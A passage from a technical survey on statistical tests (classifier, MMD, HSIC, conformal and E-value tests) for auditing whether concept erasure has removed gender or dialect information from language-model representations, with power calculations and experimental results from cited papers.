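Suppose the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes and slightly different means, and the classifier's cut-off lies halfway between the means. If its accuracy is 52%, a test that counts correct answers needs about 3,900 test examples for 80% power, while a test based on the AUROC needs about 2,600 and one based on the difference in average scores needs about 2,500.

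Testing the AUROC instead of the accuracy reduces the number of examples needed even more when the classifier's cut-off is in the wrong place. *Conformal C2ST* (Bansal, Chen and Scott, 2026) gives an example with two normal distributions whose means differ by 0.5 standard deviations in one coordinate. The best cut-off is halfway between the means and gives an accuracy of 60%, so the binomial test needs about 160 examples. Moving the cut-off by two standard deviations lowers the accuracy to 51.4%, and the binomial test then needs about 8,000. A permutation test of the same accuracy needs only about 800, because it accounts for the classifier now putting nearly everything in one class. Moving the cut-off doesn't change the order of the scores, so the AUROC is still 0.64, and a test based on it needs about 110 examples wherever the cut-off is.

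Liu and colleagues compared accuracy with average scores using the same kind of network and the same training loss. The table shows how often each test detected a real difference.

| Data | Accuracy | Difference in average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nine clusters in the plane with different shapes | 0.835 | 0.942 |
| Mixtures of normal distributions in ten dimensions | 0.472 | 0.585 |
| Particle collisions, 3,000 per sample | 0.257 | 0.399 |
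| Real and generated digits, 400 per sample | 0.646 | 0.706 |

Average scores do not always give a more powerful test than accuracy. With 5,000 collisions per sample, the test using average scores had a power of 0.447, compared with 0.592 for accuracy. This may be because a few extreme scores can distort an average. They affect the AUROC less.

Accuracy and AUROC are both poor at detecting a leak confined to a few examples. Suppose that 10 of 2,000 test biographies, all by women, still contain an obvious trace of gender, and the other 1,990 contain none. Guessing would classify about five of the ten correctly, so recognising all ten adds only about five correct answers, while the total number correct under guessing has a standard deviation of 22. A test restricted to these ten examples would give much stronger evidence of the leak, because the probability that all ten are by women is about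 1 in 1,000 under independence.

Grosso and colleagues found this weakness in practice. In one of their problems, about 10 unusual particle collisions occurred among 2,000 ordinary ones. The accuracy test detected the signal no more often than its false-alarm rate, and the AUROC also failed when the signal made up a small fraction of events. Their own statistic detected the signal. It weights each example by the estimated log-likelihood ratio, the log of how much more probable the example is under one distribution than the other, so confident predictions count far more than uncertain ones. It did better on most of their problems, though accuracy and the AUROC did better on a small dataset from monitoring a particle detector. An auditor who worries that erasure worked badly for a few individuals has good reason to use a likelihood-based statistic as well as the AUROC.

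### A classifier test is an MMD test with one learned feature

Liu and colleagues proved that the accuracy test is almost a special case of MMD. Take a trained classifier and define a single feature that equals 1/2 when it predicts class 1 and 0 when it predicts class 0. The corresponding kernel is 1/4 if the classifier assigns both points to class 1, and 0 otherwise. The mean embedding of each class is then half the share of its examples that the classifier assigns to class 1, so

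MMD = ½·|P(predict 1 | class 1) − P(predict 1 | class 0)| = |accuracy − ½|,

with accuracy averaged over the two classes. In the running example, the ideal probe assigns 49.7% of class 1 and 17.4% of class 0 to class 1. Half the difference is 0.16, which is the gap between 66% and 50%. The only mismatch with the ordinary test is the absolute value, which would also count an accuracy far below 50% as evidence of dependence.

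If the feature is the classifier's score f(z), the kernel is f(z)·f(z′) and the MMD is the absolute difference between the average scores. Either way, the classifier reduces Z to one number before the test begins. This kernel is not characteristic, so if the classifier has not learned a particular leak from the training part, even an unlimited test part may not reveal it. A deep kernel retains many learned features, and the test part still determines which combination of them separates the classes best. In the comparison above, average power across the four datasets was 0.553 for accuracy and 0.658 for average scores. Power for average scores rose to 0.704 when Liu and colleagues trained the score to maximise power instead of minimising a classification loss, but was still below the deep kernel's 0.761.

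Those results favour learned kernels, but other comparisons favour classifiers over ordinary kernels. Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained a network with one hidden layer of 20 units to distinguish machine-learning papers on different subjects. At the 0.01 significance level, with between 138 and 394 test articles, the network detected the difference in essentially every trial for all five pairs of subjects. The standard MMD test's power ranged from 0.876 to 1. The published version of *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* analysed linear classifiers on high-dimensional normal distributions with equal covariances. In that setting, the smallest difference an accuracy test can detect shrinks at the best possible rate as the sample size grows, but it is larger than the best test's by a constant factor.

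An MMD test that combines bandwidths is still safer with a few hundred examples, but a classifier becomes attractive with several thousand, especially if the concern is that a recipient will train one. Its accuracy is also easier to explain than an MMD value, and its most confident correct predictions point to the examples that leak most. The compute needed for a classifier test grows in proportion to n, while an exact MMD test needs compute that grows with n².

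### Conformal tests for weak classifiers

Bansal and colleagues developed their conformal C2ST for classifiers that rank examples usefully but predict their classes poorly. The test takes an example from one class and compares its score with those of m calibration examples from the other class. The conformal p-value is the share of calibration scores below the example's score, with the example itself included in the count and ties broken at random. If the two distributions are the same, the example is equally likely to take any rank, so the p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for any fixed scoring function, however poor.

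There are two ways to combine the values from many test examples. The "uniform" version draws a fresh calibration set for each test example and applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution of the values and a uniform distribution. This version is valid even for small samples. The "multiple" version reuses one calibration set for all test examples and checks whether the average value differs from 1/2, using a normal approximation that is accurate only in large samples.

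Bansal and colleagues tried both on a problem from astronomy, in which a generative model reconstructs images of galaxies from distorted observations. They gradually introduced a bias into the model and recorded how often each test detected it in 50 repetitions. The last column is for MMD-FUSE, the test that merges several kernels.

| Size of the bias | Accuracy | Conformal, shared calibration set | Conformal, 50 fresh calibration examples each | MMD-FUSE |
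|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 28% | 50% | 66% | 14% |
| 0.7 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 18% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28% |

They then fixed the bias at 1 and weakened the classifier by mixing its trained weights with random ones. With 80% of the mixture random, accuracy detected the bias 40% of the time, the shared version 74% and the fresh version 86%. With 90% random, the figures were 14%, 30% and 16%. The standard error of each percentage is up to 7 points, so the smaller differences could be noise, but both versions clearly beat accuracy at 80% random. MMD-FUSE did badly even though it used the training and test data together, which suggests that its standard kernels did not suit these images.

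The advantage over an ordinary classifier test is greater power, since both tests keep their false-alarm rate when the classifier is weak. Bansal and colleagues prove that if a classifier's estimate of the likelihood ratio has a root-mean-square error of η, its AUROC falls short of the best possible value by at most a constant times η^(2/3), provided that the true ratio is not nearly the same for too many pairs of examples. They also note that no rank-based method can recover any power if the AUROC is close to 1/2.

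The shared version is the practical one for erasure. A simulator can supply unlimited fresh calibration sets, but giving each of 1,000 test examples its own 50 calibration examples would require 50,000 biographies from the other class. The average conformal p-value in the shared version is one minus the AUROC, so that version is an AUROC test with a formula for its standard error. An auditor can shuffle the test labels instead of using the formula, which makes the level exact.

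### Adding data and testing again

An auditor who gets a borderline result may want to label more examples and test again, but with ordinary p-values this raises the false-alarm rate. If the auditor tests at the 0.05 level after each of five equal batches, using all the data collected so far, a perfect eraser has about a 13% chance of failing at least once.

Pandeva, Bakker and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem with E-values in *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. An E-value is a non-negative statistic whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout from a one-unit bet against independence, with no expected profit if independence holds. By Markov's inequality, the probability that an E-value reaches 20 or more under the null hypothesis is at most 1/20, so rejecting at 20 gives a test at the 0.05 level.

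Their test divides the data into batches and trains a classifier on the first. For each example in the next batch, it divides the probability that the classifier gave to the true label by that label's frequency in the batch. The batch then joins the training data, the classifier is updated, and the process repeats with the next batch. The product of all the ratios measures the evidence against independence so far. Under independence, the probability that this product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter when or why the auditor stops. Because the test uses the observed label frequencies for comparison, it also suits unbalanced classes.

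Suppose the classes are equally common and a classifier is right 52% of the time, always giving its chosen class a probability of 0.52. If the label frequencies in the batches are close to one half, each correct prediction multiplies the product by 1.04 and each wrong one by 0.96. The logarithm grows by 0.0008 per example on average, so reaching 20 takes about 3,700 examples, close to the 3,900 that the accuracy test needs for 80% power. But if the same classifier gave its chosen class a probability of 0.6, the factors would be 1.2 and 0.8, and the product would shrink towards zero despite the leak. Unlike the AUROC, an E-value depends on how realistic the classifier's probabilities are. Pandeva and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the classifier's probabilities with the label frequencies and adjusting the proportions after each batch.

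The experiments compared the E-value test with three other classifier tests on clustered data in the plane, photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, and real and generated digits, with 100 runs for each sample size. Batches had 90 examples for the clusters and 64 for the images. The E-value test reached full power with fewer examples than the other tests and kept its false-alarm rate below 5%, but it had less power than they did on the smallest samples of faces. The comparison somewhat favored the E-value test, because the other tests used five-sevenths of the data for training, one-seventh for validation and only one-seventh for the test itself.

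In further experiments, batches of 16 or 32 needed fewer examples in total than larger ones, but more rounds of training. Batches of eight reduced power on the digits, which Pandeva and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Small batches have another drawback when leakage is weak. Fitting the label frequencies to each batch after seeing its labels lowers the logarithm of an unmixed E-value by about 0.5 per batch on average. If the logarithm gains 0.0008 per example, a batch needs more than 600 examples to offset this loss.

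### How classifier tests mislead

A classifier two-sample test will pass any eraser if the classifier has not learned anything. Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, compared samples from a mixture of normal distributions with samples from a single normal distribution fitted to it. The best possible accuracy was 65%, but a neural network scored about 50% when it had too few samples or too few hidden units. They warn that anyone who wants a low score can get one by putting little effort into the classifier, and developers testing their own erasers have an incentive to do so. Showing that the classifier can predict gender from the original vectors is only a weak safeguard, because a linear probe can usually do that too, and the information left after linear erasure is nonlinear.

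Training many probes and reporting only the best causes the opposite error. With 1,000 test examples, the standard deviation of the accuracy under independence is 1.6 percentage points. Even if the eraser is perfect, the best of 20 independent probes would score about 53% on average, which would look significant for a single probe (p ≈ 0.03). The real inflation is usually smaller because the probes are correlated, as with bandwidths. The simplest solution is to choose one probe using a validation set taken from the training part. If every probe's result matters, the auditor can compare each probe's accuracy with the highest accuracy any probe reaches in each shuffle, as for layers.

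Small differences in many coordinates can also add up to high accuracy, which can surprise people who have inspected the coordinates one by one. Bischoff and colleagues shifted the mean of every coordinate by a quarter of a standard deviation. For d independent normal coordinates, the best possible accuracy is then Φ(0.125·√d), which is 55% for one coordinate, 65% for ten and 89% for 100. LEACE removes differences in means, but small differences in spread add up in the same way. Suppose Z has 768 independent normal coordinates, each with a standard deviation 5% larger in class 1 than in class 0. The best probe on any single coordinate is right about 51% of the time, but a probe that uses the sum of all the squared coordinates is right about 83% of the time, so a recipient could exploit this leak.

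Sometimes the classifier detects something other than the concept. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested generated photographs using raw pixels, accuracy was nearly perfect whether the images looked good or bad, because the generators left faint checkerboard patterns. An audit has the same problem if the two classes' texts were converted to vectors with different software versions or numerical precision. The classifier may then detect the difference in processing, and the auditor will mistake it for concept information that the eraser failed to remove.

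## Power in high-dimensional representations

Language model representations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and many people believe that kernel tests cope with this easily. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) traces this belief to several sources. One was a tutorial on distance correlation, a close relative of HSIC, which described the test's power as very good "especially for high dimensions". Another was a theorem showing that, with a bounded kernel, the error in estimating MMD² shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, however many coordinates the data have.

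The theorem is correct, but it concerns estimating the MMD, whereas an auditor has to decide whether the MMD is zero. Suppose the classes differ only by a shift in the mean that lets the best probe reach 55% accuracy. With a Gaussian kernel at the median bandwidth, MMD² is about 0.0018 if Z has ten coordinates and about 0.000025 if it has 768. An estimate with an error of 0.001 is equally accurate in both cases, but with 768 coordinates the auditor cannot use it to distinguish the shift from no shift. Reddi and colleagues suspect that people were misled by the familiar example of the mean of a normal distribution, where testing whether the mean is zero is easier than estimating it. They warn that this does not carry over to MMD.

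### Holding the difference constant

How quickly a kernel test loses power with dimension in a simulation depends on how the difference between the distributions changes as coordinates are added. Suppose two normal distributions have variance 1 in every coordinate, and one is centred at the origin. The other has mean 1 in one dimension, and in higher dimensions the experimenter can set its mean to (1, 0, …, 0) or (1, 1, …, 1). Reddi and colleagues found that earlier papers on kernel tests had made both choices without justifying either. Power fell quickly with dimension under the first choice but only slowly under the second, which made dimension seem hardly to matter in some simulations.

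Placing the mean at (1, 1, …, 1) makes the problem easier as coordinates are added. The best probe's accuracy rises from 69% with one coordinate to 94% with ten, and it is practically perfect with 768. Its accuracy stays at 69% in any dimension if the mean is at (1, 0, …, 0).

Reddi and colleagues call a series of alternatives "fair" if the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions stays constant as the dimension grows. This divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio, so it measures how much evidence each example gives, on average, to someone who knows both distributions. For tests of independence, they hold the mutual information constant instead.

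Power against fair alternatives fell with dimension in all four of their experiments. Two experiments shifted the means, one correlated a few coordinates, and one changed the variance of a single coordinate. In the MMD experiments, they tried bandwidths from far below the median to far above it, and none prevented the decline. Removing the bias from distance correlation did not help either. They describe the decline as polynomial in the dimension rather than exponential, but they present their explanation as an incomplete first step.

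### The cost for a shift in the mean

In their calculations, MMD² shrinks at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the number of coordinates. This decline alone overstates the loss of power, because the noise shrinks too. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2015) gives a power formula that includes both.

Take the unbiased estimate of MMD² with a linear kernel and n examples per class. Suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1 within each class, and let Ψ be the distance between the class means. The estimate then averages Ψ², and its noise has two parts:

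- The inner product of two unrelated examples has variance d. Averaging over the pairs within each class contributes 2d/n² per class, and the pairs between classes contribute 4d/n². The total is 8d/n², a standard deviation of √(8d)/n. This noise is present even when the classes are identical.
- If the means differ, the sample means also vary along the direction of the shift, which adds 8Ψ²/n to the variance.

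For large d the estimate is approximately normal under independence, so the test rejects when it exceeds 1.645·√(8d)/n. Power of 80% requires the average to lie 0.842 standard deviations above this threshold:

Ψ² = 1.645·√(8d)/n + 0.842·√(8d/n² + 8Ψ²/n).

The best probe has accuracy Φ(Ψ/2). Setting this to 55% gives Ψ = 0.251 and Ψ² = 0.063. With d = 768 and n = 3,250, the threshold is 0.040 and the standard deviation is 0.027, so the right-hand side is 0.040 + 0.842 × 0.027, or about 0.063. Solving for n at other dimensions gives:

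| Coordinates of Z | Examples per class for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 10 | 475 |
| 100 | 1,240 |
| 768 | 3,250 |
| 4,096 | 7,260 |

Once d is large, the required sample grows roughly with √d. An auditor who knew the direction of the shift could project Z onto it and would need only about 200 examples per class in any dimension. The additional examples are needed because the direction is unknown. Ramdas and colleagues prove that, for normal data with uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, no test can do better against a shift of a given size in an unknown direction.

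They also prove that a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth well above the median has the same power against such shifts as the linear kernel. Their simulations suggest the same is true at the median. The figures in the table therefore apply to both kernels.

Imperfect erasure produces this kind of difference. With 10,000 balanced fitting examples and 768 coordinates, LEACE's estimation error left a squared distance of about 0.31 between the class means. By the same formula, a test needs about 660 new examples per class to detect this difference.

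### Why a Gaussian kernel becomes almost linear

Differences beyond the mean are much harder to detect, because distances between examples become nearly equal in high dimensions. If Z has 768 independent normal coordinates with variance 1, the squared distance between two examples is a sum of 768 independent terms. Its mean is 1,536 and its standard deviation is 78, so most distances are between 37 and 41.

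At the median bandwidth of about 39, a typical pair has a similarity of 0.61, and about 95% of pairs fall between 0.58 and 0.64. Over such a narrow range, the exponential function is almost a straight line in the squared distance. The squared distance is

‖z − z′‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖z′‖² − 2z·z′.

The first two terms each depend on a single example, so they cancel in the formula for MMD², leaving z·z′, the linear kernel. The Gaussian kernel is still characteristic, but its sensitivity to differences beyond the class means comes only from the slight curvature of the exponential.

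More data can compensate for the loss of power in high dimensions. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, show how much is needed when the bandwidth is of the same order as the median. If the total sample size N grows more slowly than √d, MMD captures only differences in the means and in the total variance, the sum of the coordinates' variances. If N grows more slowly than d^(3/2), it mainly captures differences in means and covariances. N must grow faster still for third and fourth moments to matter. For 768 coordinates, √d is about 28 and d^(3/2) about 21,000. These growth rates omit constants, so they indicate only the order of magnitude, but many audits will have sample sizes between the two. *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) shows that when the dimension is only moderately high relative to the sample size, the test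 can detect differences in covariances and higher-order features with high power.

### What the median bandwidth misses after linear erasure

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension*, show that when two vectors both have many coordinates, the sample HSIC is approximately a constant times the sum of squared covariances between each coordinate of one vector and each coordinate of the other. A test based on it therefore has little power when the vectors depend on each other nonlinearly but all these covariances are zero. The linear eraser LEACE sets such covariances to zero, so the dependence it leaves is of this kind.

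A binary label has only one coordinate, so the theorem does not cover it directly. Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, analyse the two-sample permutation test, which applies to binary labels. They find that MMD with a Gaussian or Laplace kernel mainly detects differences in the coordinates' means and variances. If the classes' means and total variances are close enough, and d grows faster than n, the test rejects no more often than its false-alarm rate. Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, reach a similar conclusion for the energy distance.

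A Gaussian kernel test with the median bandwidth can need far more examples to detect a difference in variances when the total variance is the same in both classes. Suppose Z has 768 independent normal coordinates, all with variance 1 in class 0. If all of them have variance 1.1 in class 1, the test needs about 230 examples per class for 80% power. If half have variance 1.1 and the other half 0.9, the total is unchanged, and the test needs about 78,000 examples per class. The best probe has over 80% accuracy in either case.

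Kernel tests also lose power when the difference is concentrated in one coordinate. Reddi and colleagues used the running example, N(0,1) against N(0,4), in one of their four experiments and added noise coordinates distributed as N(0,1) in both classes. The best probe ignores the noise, so its accuracy stays at 66%. The table shows how adding 767 noise coordinates changes the sample size needed for 80% power.

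| Test | Examples per class |
|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel, informative coordinate only | fewer than 100 |
| Gaussian kernel, all 768 coordinates, median bandwidth (39) | 45,000 |
| Gaussian kernel, all 768 coordinates, bandwidth 10 | 3,500 |
| Sum of separate MMD² values for each coordinate, bandwidth 1 | 600 |

Reddi and colleagues call the median heuristic optimal for this problem because it makes MMD² largest. At a bandwidth of 10, MMD² is about a sixth as large, but the noise shrinks much more, so the test needs about a thirteenth as many examples. An auditor who combines several bandwidths should therefore include some well below the median, even if the data have no clusters.

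The last row computes the statistic for each coordinate separately and adds up the results, similar to the remedy Zhu and colleagues propose for HSIC. This works well here because the difference lies in a single coordinate. It would miss a difference that exists only in the correlation between two coordinates, and rotating the axes could also hide the difference in the table. Chakraborty and Zhang suggest a compromise that divides the coordinates into groups and measures distances in a way that preserves nonlinear differences within each group.

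An experiment by Xu and colleagues shows that power can fall well before the dimension reaches the hundreds. They split d coordinates between two vectors, X and Y, and made one coordinate of X depend on one coordinate of Y, leaving the rest as independent noise. The correlation between the dependent pair was 0.5 for half the examples and −0.5 for the other half, so their overall covariance was zero. HSIC with the median bandwidth detected the dependence reliably in reasonably large samples when d was 4, but was unreliable when d was 10 or 15. A learned kernel needed far fewer test examples. Power may fall more slowly in an audit, because a binary label has no noise coordinates, whereas both X and Y gained them here.

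Han and Shen (2021), in *Generalized kernel distance covariance in high dimensions*, prove that a wide range of kernels and bandwidths have the same power in high dimensions. Their result mainly concerns normally distributed vectors, and if two vectors are jointly normal, zero covariance already implies independence. The result therefore does not apply to the nonlinear dependence that remains after linear erasure, where the choice of bandwidth may still matter.

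### Low intrinsic dimension

The calculations so far assume 768 independent coordinates, which is pessimistic if the coordinates of real representations are strongly related. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (2021) proves that when data lie on or near a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, the level and power of a kernel test depend on the dimension of the surface, called the intrinsic dimension. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) has similar results for tests based on nearest-neighbour and kernel regression.

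Both are theoretical results about data with this structure. Neither establishes that a language model's representations have it, or that they still have it after erasure. An auditor can get a rough indication from the pairwise distances, without using any labels. For normal data with covariance matrix Σ, the variance of the noise in the linear test is 8·tr(Σ²)/n², where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The power against a mean shift therefore depends on how the variance is spread over directions. A useful summary is the effective number of coordinates:

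tr(Σ)²/tr(Σ²) = 2/v²,

where v is the standard deviation of the squared distances divided by their mean. For 768 independent coordinates with equal variance, v is 0.051 and the effective number is 768. If the auditor finds v = 0.4 instead, the effective number is only about 12. Distances then vary enough for the kernel's curvature to matter, and the median bandwidth is less of a handicap.

When the effective number of dimensions is low, a few high-variance directions dominate the distances. Whitening corrects this but raises the effective number to roughly the full dimension. An auditor who doesn't know where the leakage is has reason to test both the original and the whitened representations and correct for multiple testing.

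### Reducing the dimension before the test

The auditor could also reduce the dimension directly, for example by keeping the 50 principal components of Z, the directions in which it varies most. In the mean-shift example with 768 whitened coordinates, the sample needed for 80% power falls from 3,250 examples per class to about 910 if 50 retained directions contain the entire shift. If the directions are random, however, they contain on average only 6.5% of the squared shift, and the requirement rises to about 14,000.

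The second figure is more realistic for the residual that LEACE leaves, because that residual points in a roughly random direction in whitened coordinates. Principal components may not help with nonlinear leakage either, because the directions with the most variance may have nothing to do with the concept. Bischoff and colleagues describe the same risk for methods that project data onto random lines. If two high-dimensional distributions differ in only a few directions, most random lines are almost perpendicular to all of those directions.

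Reducing the dimension does not affect the false-alarm rate if the auditor chooses the directions without the test labels. A rejection on the reduced vectors is also evidence that the full vectors Z depend on C, because Z must depend on C if any function of Z does. A non-rejection gives no information about the discarded directions. Choosing the directions with labels from a separate training split usually works better, and learned kernels and classifiers are more flexible versions of this approach.

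### Measuring power with a positive control

Real representations do not follow any of these formulas exactly, so the auditor should measure the power of the test on the actual data. For simulated data, Reddi and colleagues describe the standard method: choose two different distributions, draw samples, run the test, repeat many times, and count the rejections. An auditor cannot draw unlimited new representations, but can plant a dependence of known size in the labels. This is a positive control, and it takes five steps:

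1. Keep the held-out erased vectors as they are and shuffle their labels, by whole groups if the data are grouped. The vectors and labels are now independent.
2. Choose a rule that assigns a label to each vector, such as "class 1 if the vector is longer than the median". The rule should put the same share p of the examples in class 1 as the real labels do.
3. Pick a random share s of the examples and replace their shuffled labels with the labels from the rule.
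4. Run the planned test with the same sample size, kernel and number of shuffles. If the test learns a kernel or classifier, repeat the training as well.
5. Repeat steps 1, 3 and 4 about 200 times and record how often the test rejects.

The planted dependence gives the two class distributions a total variation distance of exactly s. This is because, after step 3, the vectors that the rule assigns to class 1 make up a share s + (1 − s)p of class 1 and (1 − s)p of class 0, a difference of s. With balanced classes, the best possible probe therefore has an accuracy of 1/2 + s/2.

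The auditor then repeats the procedure for several values of s. If the test's level is correct, it should reject about 5% of the time at s = 0. The test's detection limit is the smallest s that it detects at least 80% of the time. With 200 repetitions, a measured power of 80% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the held-out data are plentiful, drawing a different subsample for each repetition also captures the variation between samples.

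The detection limit depends on the rule as well as the test. The table gives approximate limits for a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth, 2,000 examples per class and 768 independent normal coordinates.

| Rule for class 1 | Detection limit (TV) | Best probe accuracy at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate is positive | 0.20 | 60% |
| The whole vector is longer than the median | 0.40 | 70% |
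| One coordinate is further from zero than its median distance | none | – |

In the last row, the test's power is only about 5% even at s = 1, when a probe could predict the label perfectly from the coordinate alone. Reaching 80% power would take about 136,000 examples per class. The classes have the same mean, and their variances differ in only one of the 768 coordinates.

An auditor of a linear eraser should therefore include at least one rule of this kind, applied along a random direction. Testing the original vectors is a much weaker control, because their dependence on C is far easier to detect. With 1,000 tweets, Simai and colleagues' test detected the dependence in the original vectors every time but missed the dependence left after erasure, which it detected only in larger samples.

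## What a failure to reject establishes

Simai and colleagues ran permutation tests on the mention and sentiment versions of the DIAL data. No two subsamples of the same size shared a tweet, so the tests at each sample size amount to 20 small audits of the same eraser.

An auditor would normally have only one of these subsamples. With 2,000 tweets, 16 of the 20 auditors would have passed the eraser on each dataset. With 5,000 tweets of the mention data, seven of the 20 would have passed it.

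Because the subsamples do not overlap, the number of rejections at each size follows a binomial distribution. The table gives the range of rejection probabilities compatible with each count. Only the sample size changed, so the dependence that the test detected with larger samples was also present at 1,000 tweets, and the 20 non-rejections at that size were misses.

| Tweets per test | Mention: rejections | 95% interval | Sentiment: rejections | 95% interval |
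|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0–17% | 0 of 20 | 0–17% |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 6–44% | 4 of 20 | 6–44% |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 41–85% | 10 of 20 | 27–73% |

A fixed amount of dependence explains these counts fairly well. The noise in HSIC under independence shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so a fixed population value grows in proportion to n relative to that noise. If the noise is roughly normal, 65% power at 5,000 tweets implies that HSIC is about 2.0 standard deviations above zero. That falls to 0.8 standard deviations at 2,000 tweets, for 20% power, and 0.4 at 1,000, for 11% power. This predicts about two rejections per dataset at 1,000 tweets, so the zeros were partly due to chance.

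The 20 tests at 1,000 tweets used 20,000 tweets in total. By the same arithmetic, a single test on all 20,000 would have put HSIC about eight standard deviations above zero and would almost certainly have rejected independence. Splitting the data is a good way to measure a test's power, but failing to reject in 20 low-power tests is not strong evidence of independence.

A failure to reject favours independence only to the extent that it is less likely under dependence. Under independence, a test at the 5% level fails to reject 95% of the time. If its power against a particular dependence is 20%, it fails to reject 80% of the time under that dependence, so a failure to reject favours independence by a factor of only 1.2. The factor is 2.7 at 65% power and 95 at 99% power.

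### Probes and kernel tests miss different leaks

Simai and colleagues also tested the erased vectors with three kinds of probe not used in their main results: a four-layer neural network, a support vector machine (SVM) with a Gaussian kernel, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the labels of the most similar training examples. The table shows how often each probe predicted the concept correctly.

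| Probe | Biographies (gender) | Mention (dialect) | Sentiment (dialect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the larger class | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Neural network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| SVM | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

The largest excess over the baseline is 7.2 percentage points, for nearest neighbours on the mention data, where accuracy is 57.3%. On 1,000 test tweets, the accuracy of guessing has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so 57.3% would be about 4.6 standard deviations above the baseline, with a p-value of about 3 in a million. If 57.3% is the classifier's long-run accuracy, a test of its accuracy on 1,000 tweets would reject independence more than 99% of the time, whereas HSIC never rejected it on 1,000 tweets.

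The comparison is not quite even, because the classifier may have trained on far more than the 1,000 tweets that HSIC received. Simai and colleagues do not report the sizes of the probes' training and test sets, but twenty separate subsamples of 5,000 require at least 100,000 held-out tweets. The size of the test set hardly matters, because an accuracy of 57.3% would be significant for a single planned probe on any test set of more than about 150 tweets. Choosing the better of the two settings they tried cannot account for an excess this large either. Despite this possible difference in training data, if both results describe the same fitted eraser, the total variation distance between the two dialect classes is at least about 0.15, and an auditor with 1,000 tweets and a fixed kernel would have reported no detectable leakage.

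The result is reversed on the sentiment data. No probe beat the baseline by more than one point, yet HSIC rejected independence in half of the tests at 5,000 tweets. The class sizes may explain this. When 63.1% of the tweets belong to one class, a probe gains accuracy by guessing the smaller class only on tweets that are at least 1.7 times as probable under that class as under the larger one. If no such tweets exist, the best possible accuracy equals the baseline, although the TV could still be as high as 0.41.

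Akbari and colleagues found an even larger disagreement between two probes. They trained a network with four hidden layers to erase gender from biographies in a single step, without the repeated refinement of their full method. Neural-network probes on the result performed at chance, while an SVM with a very narrow kernel reached about 80%. When Akbari and colleagues reduced the dimension of the same vectors and retrained the neural-network probes, the probes matched the SVM. Reducing the dimension cannot add information about gender, so the probes had failed at first because the information was hard to learn. Akbari and colleagues give the same explanation.

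Akbari and colleagues propose a stricter check: whether a flexible classifier can fit even its own training data. For their full method, the training accuracy of a network with five hidden layers fell almost to chance, and they conclude that the method achieves full erasure. This is stronger evidence than low test accuracy, but it still does not prove independence. Low training accuracy shows that examples from the two classes lie too close together for this particular network to separate. Akbari and colleagues point out that an eraser could merely shuffle the two classes together in a reversible way. High training accuracy does not imply dependence either, because a large enough network can memorise random labels.

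### No test has power against every dependence

A larger set of probes and kernels would catch more of these cases, but no set catches all of them. This follows from a theorem of Berrett and colleagues that any test with a false-alarm rate of at most α has power barely above α against some dependence of a given size D, where D is the integrated squared difference between the joint density of Z and C and the product of their separate densities. The theorem applies to a binary C as long as Z is continuous and D is not too large.

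The proof uses striped distributions like the one in the discussion of erasers trained with a kernel. Let Z be uniform between 0 and 1, let the two classes be equally common, and give them the densities

1 + a·cos(2πjz) and 1 − a·cos(2πjz),

where the whole number j sets how many stripes there are. D is a²/2 whatever the value of j. Now suppose someone picks j at random from 1 to N and hands over n examples without revealing it. The more values j could have taken, the harder it is to distinguish these examples from independent data. Averaged over the N values, the power of any test is at most

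α + √(α·((1 + a²/2)ⁿ − 1)/N).

The power is no higher than this average for at least one j. Since Z is continuous, we can make N as large as we like, which takes the second term to zero.

When a = 0.14 and n = 1,000, a probe given j is right 54.5% of the time, and a test given j detects the dependence about 94% of the time. But with 420,000 possible values of j, no test at the 0.05 level has an average power above 10%. This bound holds for HSIC with any bandwidth, learned kernels, classifier tests and any combination of them.

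When a distribution defeats one test, a permutation test designed for that distribution would still reach high power once n exceeds a constant divided by D, but the auditor does not know which test that is.

Finite precision helps very little, even though it means that a computer can store only finitely many values of Z. A vector of 768 coordinates with 16 bits each has 12,288 bits. Suppose the bits are random and C records whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of ones. A probe that counts the ones in that subset always predicts C correctly. The same argument, with one possible dependence for each subset, shows that every test has almost no power on average until n comes close to 12,288. Real activations are not random bits, so this is an extreme case, but it resembles the encrypted concept that Belrose and colleagues had in mind when they doubted that anyone could block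 every nonlinear probe.

### What smoothness assumptions restore

Tests regain power when the auditor can rule out very fine stripes. Berrett and colleagues split the dependence into waves of different frequencies, multiply the strength of each wave by a penalty that grows with its frequency, and require the total to stay below a fixed bound, so any fine stripes must be faint. The smoothness s measures how fast the penalty grows.

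Under this assumption, they construct a permutation test that detects every dependence whose distance from independence, √D, is above a threshold proportional to

n^(−2s/(4s + d)),

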